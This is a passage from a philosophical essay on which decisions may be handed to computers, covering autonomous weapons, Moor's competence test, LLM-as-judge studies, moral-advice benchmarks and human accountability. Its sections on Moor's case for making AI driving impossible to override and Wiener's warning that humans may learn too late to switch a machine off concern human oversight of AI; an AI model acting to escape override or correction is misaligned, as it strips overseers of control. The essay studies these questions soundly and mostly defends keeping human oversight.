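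The argument still has difficulties. The contract is a philosophical model that no soldier signs, and its terms are meant to benefit soldiers on both sides, for instance by sparing them needless suffering. If machines recognised surrender more reliably than frightened young men do, soldiers might want a contract that allowed their use. Skerker and colleagues would answer that nobody can give a machine a permission, because a machine cannot hold one.

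But the officer who launches the weapon can hold a permission, so the argument then depends on whether he is the one who targets its victims. They agree that he is when the weapon is simple. When it is very sophisticated, they say that he has outsourced the killing, even though the machine is still not a moral agent. It is hard to say how much more sophisticated than a guided missile a weapon must be before the officer is no longer doing the killing himself. They do not claim to have settled whether autonomous weapons are always wrong, and one of the three does not find death by robot any worse than death by terrorist.

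In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) show that a concern for individual rights need not lead to a ban on autonomous weapons. Earlier defenders of these weapons had mostly argued from their consequences. Simpson and Müller defend them within just war theory, without assuming that a benefit to some people automatically justifies a wrong to others.

### What governments have agreed about human decisions

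Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts agreed by consensus on 4 September 2026 on the elements of a possible international instrument, but did not settle its legal form, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The treaty's seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with those elements.

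The conference ended early on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The experts may recommend making it a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* says the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

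States disagreed more about whether a treaty should require human control of these weapons than about human control itself. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report by The Guardian, American officials said human control of autonomous weapons was a subject of that week's talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Washington was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty. Prompt Media reports that the UN holds states and individuals responsible under international law because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This position does not specify how much a person must decide before the weapon fires.

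The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has urged states to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines". It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and on those that directly target people. The first ban is based on a worry about outcomes, so it wouldn't cover a weapon that behaves predictably. The second is much closer to the argument from dignity, since it would apply however accurate the weapon became. The ICRC would restrict other autonomous weapons but not ban them, so a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles might remain lawful.

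### What people need to do for themselves

Delegation may also harm the people who used to make the decisions. In *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do*, Lenman (2001) argues that machines which provide what people could once provide for themselves may sometimes be "a dubious blessing". He reasons that the value of many goods depends on how they come about, particularly on what people contribute to them. If a machine takes over that contribution, some of the value may disappear even when the product is just as good. For example, someone who reaches a summit by helicopter misses the achievement of climbing the mountain.

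This argument is weak when one person decides another's fate. A judge may find that her work gives her life meaning, but an innocent man could fairly object to going to prison so that she can keep doing it. Patients have the same complaint against a surgeon who refuses to use a better machine because he enjoys operating. In these cases the good that matters most, a just sentence or a successful operation, belongs to someone other than the person doing the work.

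Lenman's point is much stronger when the people who decide must also live with the decision. If a machine chose a country's aims, it might choose well, but the citizens would no longer be governing themselves. They would have lost something even if they approved of every aim. Moor, too, would never leave the choice of aims to computers.

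## The view that competence should settle who decides

Moor was willing to consider a computer for any decision it could make well enough, except the choice of aims. He wrote three years after Weizenbaum's book appeared, and he thought that both enthusiasts and critics of artificial intelligence had made up their minds before they had enough evidence.

### Competence as a matter of evidence

Moor thought that how well a computer performs an intellectual task was an empirical question. People could gather evidence one task at a time, and for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match humans. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, had predicted that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in the visible future". Moor found no strong evidence for that. He was also unconvinced by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus,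 who thought further progress extremely unlikely because people grasp a situation as a whole, without analysing it. Moor agreed that it feels this way, but replied that a computer might still be able to carry out processes people are not aware of.

Logicians have proved that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running, but people seem to have the same limitation, so the proof does not settle the matter either. It is more useful to compare a computer with people doing the same job. In 1979 the results were mixed. DENDRAL, a program that Buchanan and Lederberg helped to develop, could identify certain families of molecules from laboratory data as well as the best chemists, but in most of chemistry it did no better than a novice.

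What counts as evidence of competence depends on the kind of decision. Moor distinguished decisions under clear standards, which people can mark as correct or incorrect, from decisions under fuzzy standards, where at least some are hard to mark. Betting on horses has a clear standard, so we can judge a bettor by how often she wins, and it hardly matters how well she explains her picks. Grading essays has a fuzzy standard. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades are correct, but a colleague can ask why an essay got a B and judge whether the answer makes sense. The fuzzier the standard, the more justifications count as evidence of competence.

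Many morally weighty decisions involve both clear and fuzzy questions. Whether the benefits office overpaid the woman is a fairly clear question, but whether it should take back money she has already spent on rent is a fuzzy one.

Moor's example of a program that could justify its advice was MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics, often before the laboratory had identified the bacteria. It worked from more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion or an action, and it could show a doctor why it had requested a piece of information and how it had reached its advice. A doctor could therefore check the advice without knowing the program's overall record. In an early evaluation, experts accepted its recommendations in 75% of cases, though they disagreed among themselves about some treatments.

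Moor thought looking inside a program was useful but not essential, since people judge one another's competence without looking inside anyone's head. Judging competence this way works for MYCIN, whose explanations came from the same rules as its advice, but it works less well for a program that can write a good justification for a decision it reached in some other way.

### The informed outsider

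Weizenbaum thought a computer, as an outsider to human life, would always judge on unacceptable grounds. Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may make better medical decisions than anybody in the community she visits, and a computer that never catches an infection may be very good at treating one. An informed outsider can be competent, even though there may be good reasons not to give outsiders power.

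Moor also complained that Weizenbaum never made clear whether the "bases" of a decision were the computer's internal workings or the justifications it could give. If a computer judge justified its sentences with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, he saw no reason to call it incompetent just because it worked in an unfamiliar way.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an alien intelligence must make bad decisions, but a weaker one to Weizenbaum, who allowed that the decisions might be correct. The doctor is also a convenient example, because an infection responds to the same drug whoever has it, while the right criminal sentence depends partly on what the community thinks the offence deserves. A computer could learn what the community thinks, but people from the community would have to check whether it had.

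### Three maxims and their exceptions

Moor considered three rules that might limit what computers decide, and found a counterexample to each.

One proposed rule is that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. People enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that told them which shoe to put on first would only make life worse. But if a computer could save many lives by diagnosing and treating illness much better than doctors, the doctors' wish to do this work themselves would not be a good enough reason to stop the computer from doing it.

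The second is that computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently. Moor made exceptions for very dull or dangerous work, such as some factory jobs and long space voyages, where he thought somewhat worse decisions were better than making people do the work. This is reasonable when the people spared the work also bear the mistakes, or when the mistakes are minor. It would not justify a benefits office using a less accurate program because its officials found the files boring, since the woman would bear the mistakes.

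The third is that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. Moor imagined that computers drove cars far more safely than people, and that accidents rose sharply whenever a passenger took over. He argued that it would then be better to make overriding impossible. The example is persuasive for cars because a passenger who grabs the wheel endangers other people within seconds. That reason doesn't apply when a woman disputes a debt, because she endangers nobody and an official can take a week to look at her file.

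Moor rejected all three as general rules. He proposed judging each use of a computer by whether it served people's goals and values better than a human decision-maker would. People would have to keep asking what the computer was competent to do, how anyone had shown this, and why it was better to use a computer than a person. People should give no weight to a computer's decision until someone has rigorously tested the computer. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer had only listed the 20% of staff with the least seniority. He expected economic pressure to discourage people from asking such questions.

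### When fewer mistakes are not enough

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 benefit cases a year. Its officials get 6% of them wrong, and a program would get 4% wrong, so switching to the program would mean 2,000 fewer wrong decisions a year. If the program's mistakes were of the same kind, fell on the same sorts of people and were as easy to challenge, keeping the officials just so that humans make the decisions would be hard to defend.

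Now suppose that all of the program's mistakes fall on the 10,000 claimants who have irregular earnings. The officials used to get 6% of this group's cases wrong, or 600. The program gets 4,000 wrong, or 40%. The program still makes 2,000 fewer mistakes in total than the officials did, but a claimant with irregular earnings is now nearly seven times as likely to have her case decided wrongly. She could fairly ask why people like her should face more mistakes so that everyone else faces fewer.

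Or suppose the program's mistakes are spread evenly but nobody can appeal against them. If appeals used to correct half of the officials' 6,000 mistakes, 3,000 people were left with a wrong decision, compared with 4,000 under the program. The program lowers that number only if appeals used to correct less than a third of the officials' mistakes.

Moor could accept all this, because he wanted people to examine the consequences of using a computer as well as its competence. But his approach values appeals only for their results, so a sufficiently accurate program would not need them. Someone who thinks the agency owes each claimant reasons she can dispute would want to keep appeals even if they rarely changed a decision.

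### Whether the exception can be kept apart

Moor's one exception, the choice of basic goals and values, also covers the priorities among them. People judge every other decision by these values and have no further standard for judging the values themselves. A computer that could change them might promote computers' welfare at the expense of humans. Moor thought barring computers from these choices would rule out very little, because people rarely change their basic goals.

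Deborah Johnson disagrees. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025), she argues that the choice of values cannot be kept away from computers, because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined in computer decision-making.

The benefits agency shows how this can happen. Suppose that of the officials' 6,000 mistakes, 2,000 stop payments to people who are entitled to them and 4,000 pay people who are not. Of the program's 4,000 mistakes, 3,500 stop payments wrongly and 500 make them wrongly. The program makes fewer mistakes, but it is the worse choice for anyone who thinks that wrongly stopping a payment is more than two and a third times as bad as wrongly making one. Accuracy tests cannot determine that ratio, because it depends on how much a family's rent matters compared with public money. Any program that decides these cases must apply some such ratio,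 even if nobody wrote one down.

Moor could reply that people should set the ratio and the computer should only apply it. That is possible when programmers write the rule by hand, but a program that learns from past decisions also learns whatever ratio those decisions implied. Since Moor included priorities among what computers must not decide, his exception covers far more than he supposed. The exception may still be useful as a duty for people to find out what trade-offs a program makes and decide whether to accept them. But it cannot separate decisions that involve values from those that do not, and Johnson seems to be right about this.

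### Predicting what defendants will do

Bail provides one of the best-known comparisons of machine and human decisions. A judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial in jail or at liberty, and is supposed to base the decision on what the defendant would do if released. That standard is unusually clear, but nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, points out that this may make judges harsher, because only mistaken releases ever come to light.

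Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, addressed the difficulty partly by relying on courts' almost random assignment of cases, which means that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and had a program pick which of them to jail as well. They then compared the result with that of stricter judges who jailed the same share of defendants.

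In one simulation, the program reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues found that it could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

If people are in jail who could safely go home, that is a strong argument for using such a program. But these are the largest gains from a simulation, and no court had handed its decisions to the program. The study also measured only prediction, which is part of a bail judge's job. Even if a program correctly estimates that a defendant has a one-in-five chance of missing his trial, that doesn't settle whether the risk is high enough to jail him. Kleinberg and colleagues noted that judges may care about things the program does not predict, and they wanted users of such tools to be clear about how a prediction leads to a decision.

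### Language models as judges

A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learns from huge amounts of text and can both make predictions and write legal opinions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment was a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, based on a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

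Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had decided much the same way, while the professional judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, without success.

The experiment measures which facts influence a decision, but not whether the decision is correct. By the usual view of a judge's job, the model did better, because it followed the law and ignored a legally irrelevant fact. But few people would want the students as judges, as Posner and Saran observed. Experienced judges may have learnt to recognise when a rule would produce an unjust result. Moor's test of competence does not help much here, since the disagreement is about what a good judge does.

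In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a second experiment, about which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors of fact or law, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner still wanted human judges, partly because it is unclear whether the reasons a model gives actually led to its decision. This is a serious problem for anyone who follows Moor, because when standards are fuzzy, a program's justifications are the main evidence of its competence.

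Models do not apply rules this reliably in every test. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Their factual correctness averaged 72%, but their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time. The examiners warned that the models' fluent writing could mislead inexperienced lawyers.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, made a much larger comparison, collecting about 50,000 decisions on six sets of short cases from laypeople, legal professionals including judges, and three language models. People balanced the legal rule against fairness in the particular case. The models instead largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice.

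The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. Consistency is usually an advantage, but a model with a bad rule will apply it to everyone. The result also supports Johnson's objection, because if a sentence in the instructions can switch a model from deciding by law to deciding by justice, whoever writes the instructions decides how merciful the court will be.

Newer models may be less rigid. *JusticeAxis* (2026) classes legal judgements as sound, too rigid in applying rules, or using discretion without a legal basis. By its standard, 90.6% of the judgements of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were sound, 5.5% were too rigid and 3.9% used discretion without a legal basis. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, was sound in only 54.7% of cases, and its most common fault was discretion without a legal basis, at 30.5%. Legal search raised its share of sound judgements to 80.5% and almost eliminated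 that fault, but slightly increased the share that were too rigid. These scores suggest that rigidity is not a permanent feature of language models. They still depend on where the benchmark draws the line between rigidity and sound judgement, the question that divided Posner's judges from his students.

### Moral advice and the people who rate it

*Limitations of Computational Morality* cites a later remark by Moor that it is an "open and empirical question" how much robots can learn about ethics. In 2008 Blay Whitby, of the University of Sussex, suggested an easier question: under what circumstances, if any, would people accept a moral judgement from a machine? He argued that such circumstances exist. Developers had already tried to introduce systems that gave advice on patient care, entitlement to benefits and even medical ethics. If people accept such judgements, machines can take over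 some of the judging, whether or not they understand it. Whitby thought this made the practical moral problems urgent.

Whitby did not claim that the change was desirable. He warned that computers only appear free of prejudice and in practice can express their designers' prejudices. His question also differs from Moor's, because people may accept bad advice. ELIZA's users, for example, confided in a program that understood nothing.

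Later research has largely confirmed that people accept moral advice from machines. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that people found GPT-4's evaluations more rational, trustworthy and intelligent than the human-written ones. It also describes a 2025 experiment in which people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above that of an expert ethicist.

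Such ratings may partly reflect how well the advice is written. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports a pilot study that tried to reduce this effect by giving GPT-4 a reply by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah to imitate. Participants then compared the usefulness of its advice and his on 20 dilemmas from his *New York Times* column. But well-written advice can seem useful without being right.

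Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, came closer to the kind of test Moor wanted, because they asked about reasons as well as verdicts. Six models and a group of people without philosophical training answered questions about 12 published moral dilemmas. Then 590 raters compared pairs of answers on how well each identified what mattered, weighed it, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and recognised what further information was needed. No model did significantly worse than the people on any of these five criteria. The largest advantage was GPT-4o's on identifying what mattered, which implies that raters would prefer its answer to a person's only about 58% of the time.

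Kilov and colleagues suspected that the published dilemmas were too easy because their writers had already removed everything irrelevant. For a second experiment, they wrote 12 new dilemmas that mixed the important facts with unimportant details. On these, several models did significantly worse than people at finding the important facts. This is a more realistic test for a benefits office or a court, where the fact that matters may be a single line in a long file.

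Seth Lazar, who worked on that study, later assessed newer models more favourably. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which professional philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis of each dilemma should include. Models had scored poorly when they wrote free answers. Zhu and Lazar asked them to write checklists instead. Across 100 cases, the checklists of three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' checklists. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' items broke the benchmark's own rule about generality, and that rewriting those items raised the models' original scores by an average of 18.4 points.

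The philosophers' checklists were an imperfect measure. Zhu and Lazar found that a very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81.2% of the checklists while scoring only 54.4% on free answers. Either even tiny models can identify most of what matters morally, or a long list will fairly easily cover most of a checklist. A judge must also decide which considerations should prevail, and the coverage figures do not measure that. Another program marked the answers, and in the Polish exam automatic marks differed substantially from those of human examiners.

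Models may also draw on a narrower range of values than people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the reasons people and models gave for their judgements on real dilemmas, sorting those reasons into 60 values. The ten most common values accounted for 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. A court that replaced many judges with one model might therefore become more consistent partly by overlooking considerations that some judges would have noticed.

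Even perfect agreement with people would not show that a machine was right. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings. Kilov and colleagues compare this kind of success to that of a program that perfectly predicts how people answer arithmetic questions. Such a program would reproduce people's mistakes, including the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

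Experts disagree about moral questions, and often no one can check their answers the way one can check arithmetic. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from a professional ethicist's judgements on sample cases. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it would approximate the views of the one who trained it. Two hospitals with different ethicists could each have a program that matched its trainer's judgements perfectly, and the two programs could still give opposite advice about the same patient refusing treatment.

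## The view that someone must always answer for the decision

When two hospitals' programs give opposite advice about the same patient, a test of accuracy may not show which is correct. The patient's family can still ask who will explain the decision and who will put things right if it was a mistake. Some writers think these questions matter most. They would let machines make many decisions, but only if a person remains answerable for what the machines do.

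### The slide attributed to IBM

A famous slogan for this view is that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". It appears on a page that circulates online, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course.

There is little evidence of where the principle came from. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image of it to a Twitter post from February 2017, whose author said it came from internal IBM training. Someone had apparently found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times without finding a copy. The page may still be genuine, since branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived, but its date and source depend on one person's word. Book and Sword's *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023)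 adds only its author's recollection of hearing the principle in computer science.

The slogan's argument works only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it, but people often answer for decisions that others made. A newspaper editor answers for articles that reporters wrote, and a manager could similarly answer for a computer's decision. The philosophers who share the slogan's concern mostly conclude only that someone must answer for the decision, even if a computer makes it.

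Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, also rejects the premise, arguing that people can monitor a program far more closely than an employee and change it far more drastically when it misbehaves. They cannot punish it socially, but Masley sees punishment as only a means to an end.

This is a good reason to test and correct programs, but it treats accountability only as a way to control the decision-maker. People harmed by a decision need more than that. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze describes a loan applicant who can ask a human adviser for reasons, explain why they are bad, and complain to a supervisor or a regulator. A program may have no way to consider that she is a student who qualifies for a special offer, and she may not know whom to complain to. Goetze points out that these problems remain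 however accurate the program is.

### The search for one culprit

The philosopher John Ladd argued in 1989 that several people can be responsible for the same thing. If a programmer is responsible for an accident, a manager may be responsible too, even if the manager's part was indirect. If an inquiry stops at the programmer, the manager avoids blame, and everyone involved has a reason to blame somebody else. Ladd also warned that blaming the whole team can also prevent improvement if nobody investigates what went wrong.

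Ladd called the search for someone to punish "negative responsibility". He contrasted it with "positive responsibility", the duty to consider what one's work may do to other people, which begins before any accident. Donald Gotterbarn, who helped write a code of ethics for computing professionals, took up the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his example of an X-ray device that moved up and down a pole. A programmer wrote the code that moved it to whatever height a technician set, without considering that a patient might be in the way. A technician later set it to the height of the table, not realising that a patient was still underneath, and the device crushed them. Someone looking for a culprit would probably blame only the technician. Gotterbarn thought the programmer had also failed in a moral duty, whatever the law required of him.

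### Machines that look like agents

People can also avoid responsibility by blaming the machine, and engineers can encourage this through their design. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued in 1992 that computers cannot be moral agents because they have no intentions. But a program that converses like a person can seem to be an agent, and a user who controls one small part of a large system may stop feeling responsible for what the system does.

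APACHE is a program that helps hospitals judge when further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, explains that its designers recommend it only for consultation, so that doctors weigh its advice but decide for themselves whether to withdraw life support. But if the advice keeps proving right, overworked staff may start following it out of habit, and the program will in effect make the decision. Cummings calls this a "moral buffer" because it lets a doctor believe that the computer turned off the life support.

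That doctor would overlook how much the program leaves undecided. According to Cummings, people generally consider APACHE good at predicting outcomes for groups, not individuals. If 97 in every 100 patients with similar readings died, somebody would still have to decide whether a 3% chance of survival was worth weeks of painful treatment to this patient, and would owe her family an explanation.

Friedman and Kahn wanted designers to make it obvious that people are in charge. They suggested letting users handle files and objects directly instead of through a program that seems like an assistant, involving users in the design, and choosing programs that recommend actions over programs that take them. Writing about expert systems in 1996, K. Cass argued that an expert user is less responsible for a bad outcome if her employer makes her follow the program's advice regardless of her own assessment.

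Some evidence suggests that people check machines more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Cummings describes an experiment from 2000 in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick required people to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights. People who were held more accountable made fewer errors from relying on the automation and performed better overall. This suggests that making someone answerable can prevent harm as well as determine who explains it afterwards, though the experiment doesn't show how doctors would behave after years with a program that is nearly always right.

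### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Helen Nissenbaum worried that computers were making it normal for nobody to answer for harm. In 1996 she described four barriers to accountability, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updates them.

One barrier is the problem of many hands, a phrase that NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* credits to the political scientist Dennis Thompson. Blame normally requires that the same person caused the harm and was at fault. In computing, the operator who starts a machine may have done nothing wrong, and the mistake may be in a part of the program that someone else wrote years earlier. Several teams may have written the rest, their work may depend on other companies' software, and the hardware may also be faulty.

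Bugs become a barrier to accountability when people treat them as inevitable. Since people expect errors in a large program, an error that injures someone can look like a natural hazard instead of a person's mistake. But what counts as inevitable changes over time. Once programmers have a tool that catches a certain kind of error, failing to use it may be negligent.

People can also blame the computer itself, especially when it does a job that a person used to do and answer for. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Her remaining barrier, ownership without liability, is a business practice. Software companies claim strong property rights in their programs but use their licences to disclaim responsibility for how well the programs work.

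The Therac-25 radiation machine shows how such barriers combine. A technician could enter wrong data, correct it so the screen looked right, and start the treatment without knowing that the dose was lethal. The only warning was the error code "Malfunction 54", which did not make the danger clear. One operator testified that she had got used to the machine's many cryptic messages, most of which were unrelated to patient safety. She tended to ignore them and so missed an overdose.

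An investigator looking for a single culprit could have blamed this operator, since people often blame whoever was nearest to a machine when it failed, or blamed the computer, since the software did contain an error. Either finding would leave out everyone else whose failures contributed to the overdoses, including whoever designed such an uninformative warning. Any one of these failures might have been harmless without the others, but many of these people could have acted differently, and each of them owed the patients an account of why they hadn't. The case is a weaker example of ownership without liability, because that barrier mainly concerns the terms on which companies sell software.

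An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several remedies that Nissenbaum proposed. She wanted clear standards for producing safe software, which would make it easier to tell a negligent error from an unavoidable one. She thought people should presume that someone is accountable for a malfunction unless careful inquiry shows that it was nobody's fault. She also proposed strict liability for defective consumer software and for software that greatly affects individuals or society.

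Strict liability gives companies a reason to take care, and it compensates victims who could never work out which of fifty engineers made the mistake. But if one of the Therac-25's victims had been compensated, the next hospital still would not have known what the error message "Malfunction 54" meant.

Programs that learn from data give their makers new excuses. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with the 94% accuracy its developers promised. When it misses a tumour, the developers can reply that it is performing as expected. That does not answer the patient's complaint, because people chose to accept 94% and decided whether a doctor would recheck the cases the program cleared. Some companies also cite trade secrets to keep out independent auditors, who might discover how such decisions were made.

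### When handing over control becomes abdication

None of this rules out letting machines decide. In *Computers in control* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Kuflik asked how much decision-making people could responsibly hand over to computers. He first distinguished six senses of "responsible". Two of these, causal responsibility and role responsibility, are also on Hart's list. Functional role responsibility is the job a thing does in a larger system, as when a thermostat keeps a room warm. Moral accountability belongs to beings who can answer for their conduct. In the honorific sense, calling someone "responsible" is a compliment for taking their duties seriously. Oversight responsibility is the duty to supervise how others do their work.

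A computer can be responsible in the causal and functional senses. The benefits program caused the woman's letter to go out, and its function was to match files. Kuflik denied that computers have the capacities that make people moral agents. Without those capacities, it is hard to see how a computer could deserve the compliment, owe the duties of a position or be the final overseer. Daniel Dennett, however, suggested in 1997 that a computer able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires could be morally responsible. William Bechtel also thought that computers could be responsible for their decisions, but he held that people would still be responsible for preparing them to take that responsibility.

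Kuflik concluded that people may hand over a great deal of authority but must always keep oversight. It can be rational to defer to greater expertise, whether human or artificial, as a patient defers to a doctor. But those who defer abdicate their responsibility unless they are prepared to review, at least from time to time, whether the expert is working as authorised, and to withdraw the authority if it is not.

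Suppose the benefits agency lets its program decide all 100,000 cases a year. Every three months, experienced officials decide 500 randomly chosen cases again without seeing the program's answers, and the head of the agency will switch the program off if it does worse than agreed. By Kuflik's standard, this could be a rational transfer of control. If the agency dismissed those officials and stopped checking, it would have abdicated, even if the program kept making the same number of mistakes.

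Kuflik also distinguished overriding a computer in a particular case from overriding it through periodic reviews. The distinction helps with a disagreement between Ladd and Moor. Ladd thought people must be able to take back control whenever a computer error could be disastrous, while Moor imagined cars so safe that passengers should not be able to override them. On Kuflik's account, passengers might not need a way to override the car, as long as someone reviews the accident records and can take the cars off the road.

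Periodic review comes too late for some decisions, though. If a review in March finds that the program wrongly demanded money in January, the agency can repay it, but a hospital that learns in March that it withdrew life support too early can do nothing for that patient. The case for having a person check a decision before it takes effect is therefore stronger when the decision is harder to undo.

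Review also depends on having people who still know how to do the work. Kuflik warned that people will become more prone to error if they lose touch with the human experience that programmers drew on to write a program. An agency that has employed no caseworkers for ten years can't decide 500 cases again, even if its rules require it to.

### What answering for a decision can achieve

Having someone answer for a program's mistakes does not make the program good enough to use. The head of the agency might know that the program gets 40% of cases wrong for claimants with irregular earnings. She could explain every mistake, apologise and repay the money, but leave the program running. The claimants could still fairly say that she should not be using it at all. Kuflik's view allows for this, because it requires an overseer to withdraw authority from a program that fails. But the overseer can do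 that only if someone has decided how many mistakes of each kind are too many, and that decision requires the sort of evidence that Moor wanted.

People can also easily claim responsibility without answering to anyone. Cooper and colleagues use a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a "forum", such as an oversight committee or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose sanctions. A minister who says she takes full responsibility for a program, but releases no records and allows no appeals, is not accountable by this definition.

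Requiring someone to answer for every decision seldom forces an agency to reject a more accurate program, because the agency can usually appoint somebody to answer for it. The agency does have to pay for staff and records, which it may be reluctant to do if it bought the program to save money.

It is harder to say whether someone can answer for a decision they could not have understood. Goetze's article for the Blog of the APA argues that people can take responsibility without being to blame. A parent may have to apologise for a child's behaviour, explain it and clean up the mess, even if the parent could not have predicted it. People who build or use a computer system have a similar relation to what it does. But they cannot explain what they do not understand, so Goetze accepts that they should replace any system whose decisions nobody can explain. *Recommendations for Future Development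 of Artificial Agents* similarly argues that developers should ensure humans can be responsible for what such machines do. Some philosophers also demand "meaningful human control".

It may not be necessary to replace every unexplainable system. An official who doesn't know why a program flagged a debt can still compare the payslips with the payments and decide the case afresh. The official can then explain the final decision to the woman, who can check and dispute the reasons, even though the program remains unexplainable.

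That solution doesn't work as well for predictions. If a program predicts that a defendant will probably reoffend, no file contains the right answer, and a judge who doesn't know how the program reached its score can't explain it to him. She can answer for relying on the score, and she may have good reasons, such as the program's record with thousands of other defendants. The defendant would then know why the court trusts the program, but not what about him made the score so high.

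## New technology as an experiment on society

A judge can cite a program's record with thousands of other defendants only after courts have used it on that many people. The first defendants had no such record to reassure them, because the court was still finding out what the program did by using it on them. Some engineers and philosophers think most new technology is like this. They think anyone who puts an untried technology into use is experimenting on the people it affects, and must justify it as an experiment.

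Much of the appeal of this view comes from a comparison with medicine. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), John Danaher asks readers to imagine that Steve Jobs had unveiled a revolutionary cancer drug in January 2007 instead of the first iPhone. People would have insisted on a decade of trials before anyone could buy the drug, but nobody did so for the phone, although some of its effects on society were uncertain and others completely unknown.

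### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he told an audience of American scientists that people might learn what their machines were doing too late to stop them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them, and that people can therefore always step in and change what they do. He pointed to draughts programs that learned from their games and could clearly beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but warned that a fast machine may finish its task long before they understand it, when criticism can no longer prevent harm.

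Being able to switch the machine off does not solve this. Wiener wrote that people who lack information about a machine's effects may not know "until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which patients' muscles may be sound but they cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. He also imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. Its owner might go bankrupt, surrounded by bottles nobody would buy, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

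Arthur Samuel, who wrote the draughts program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either its programmer's own or derived from those by rules the programmer specified. As quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he also claimed, "Wiener to the contrary", that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in.

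Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that the field was no threat to man and that some problems "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines". In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and complained that people who shared them were attacking the computer for human failings.

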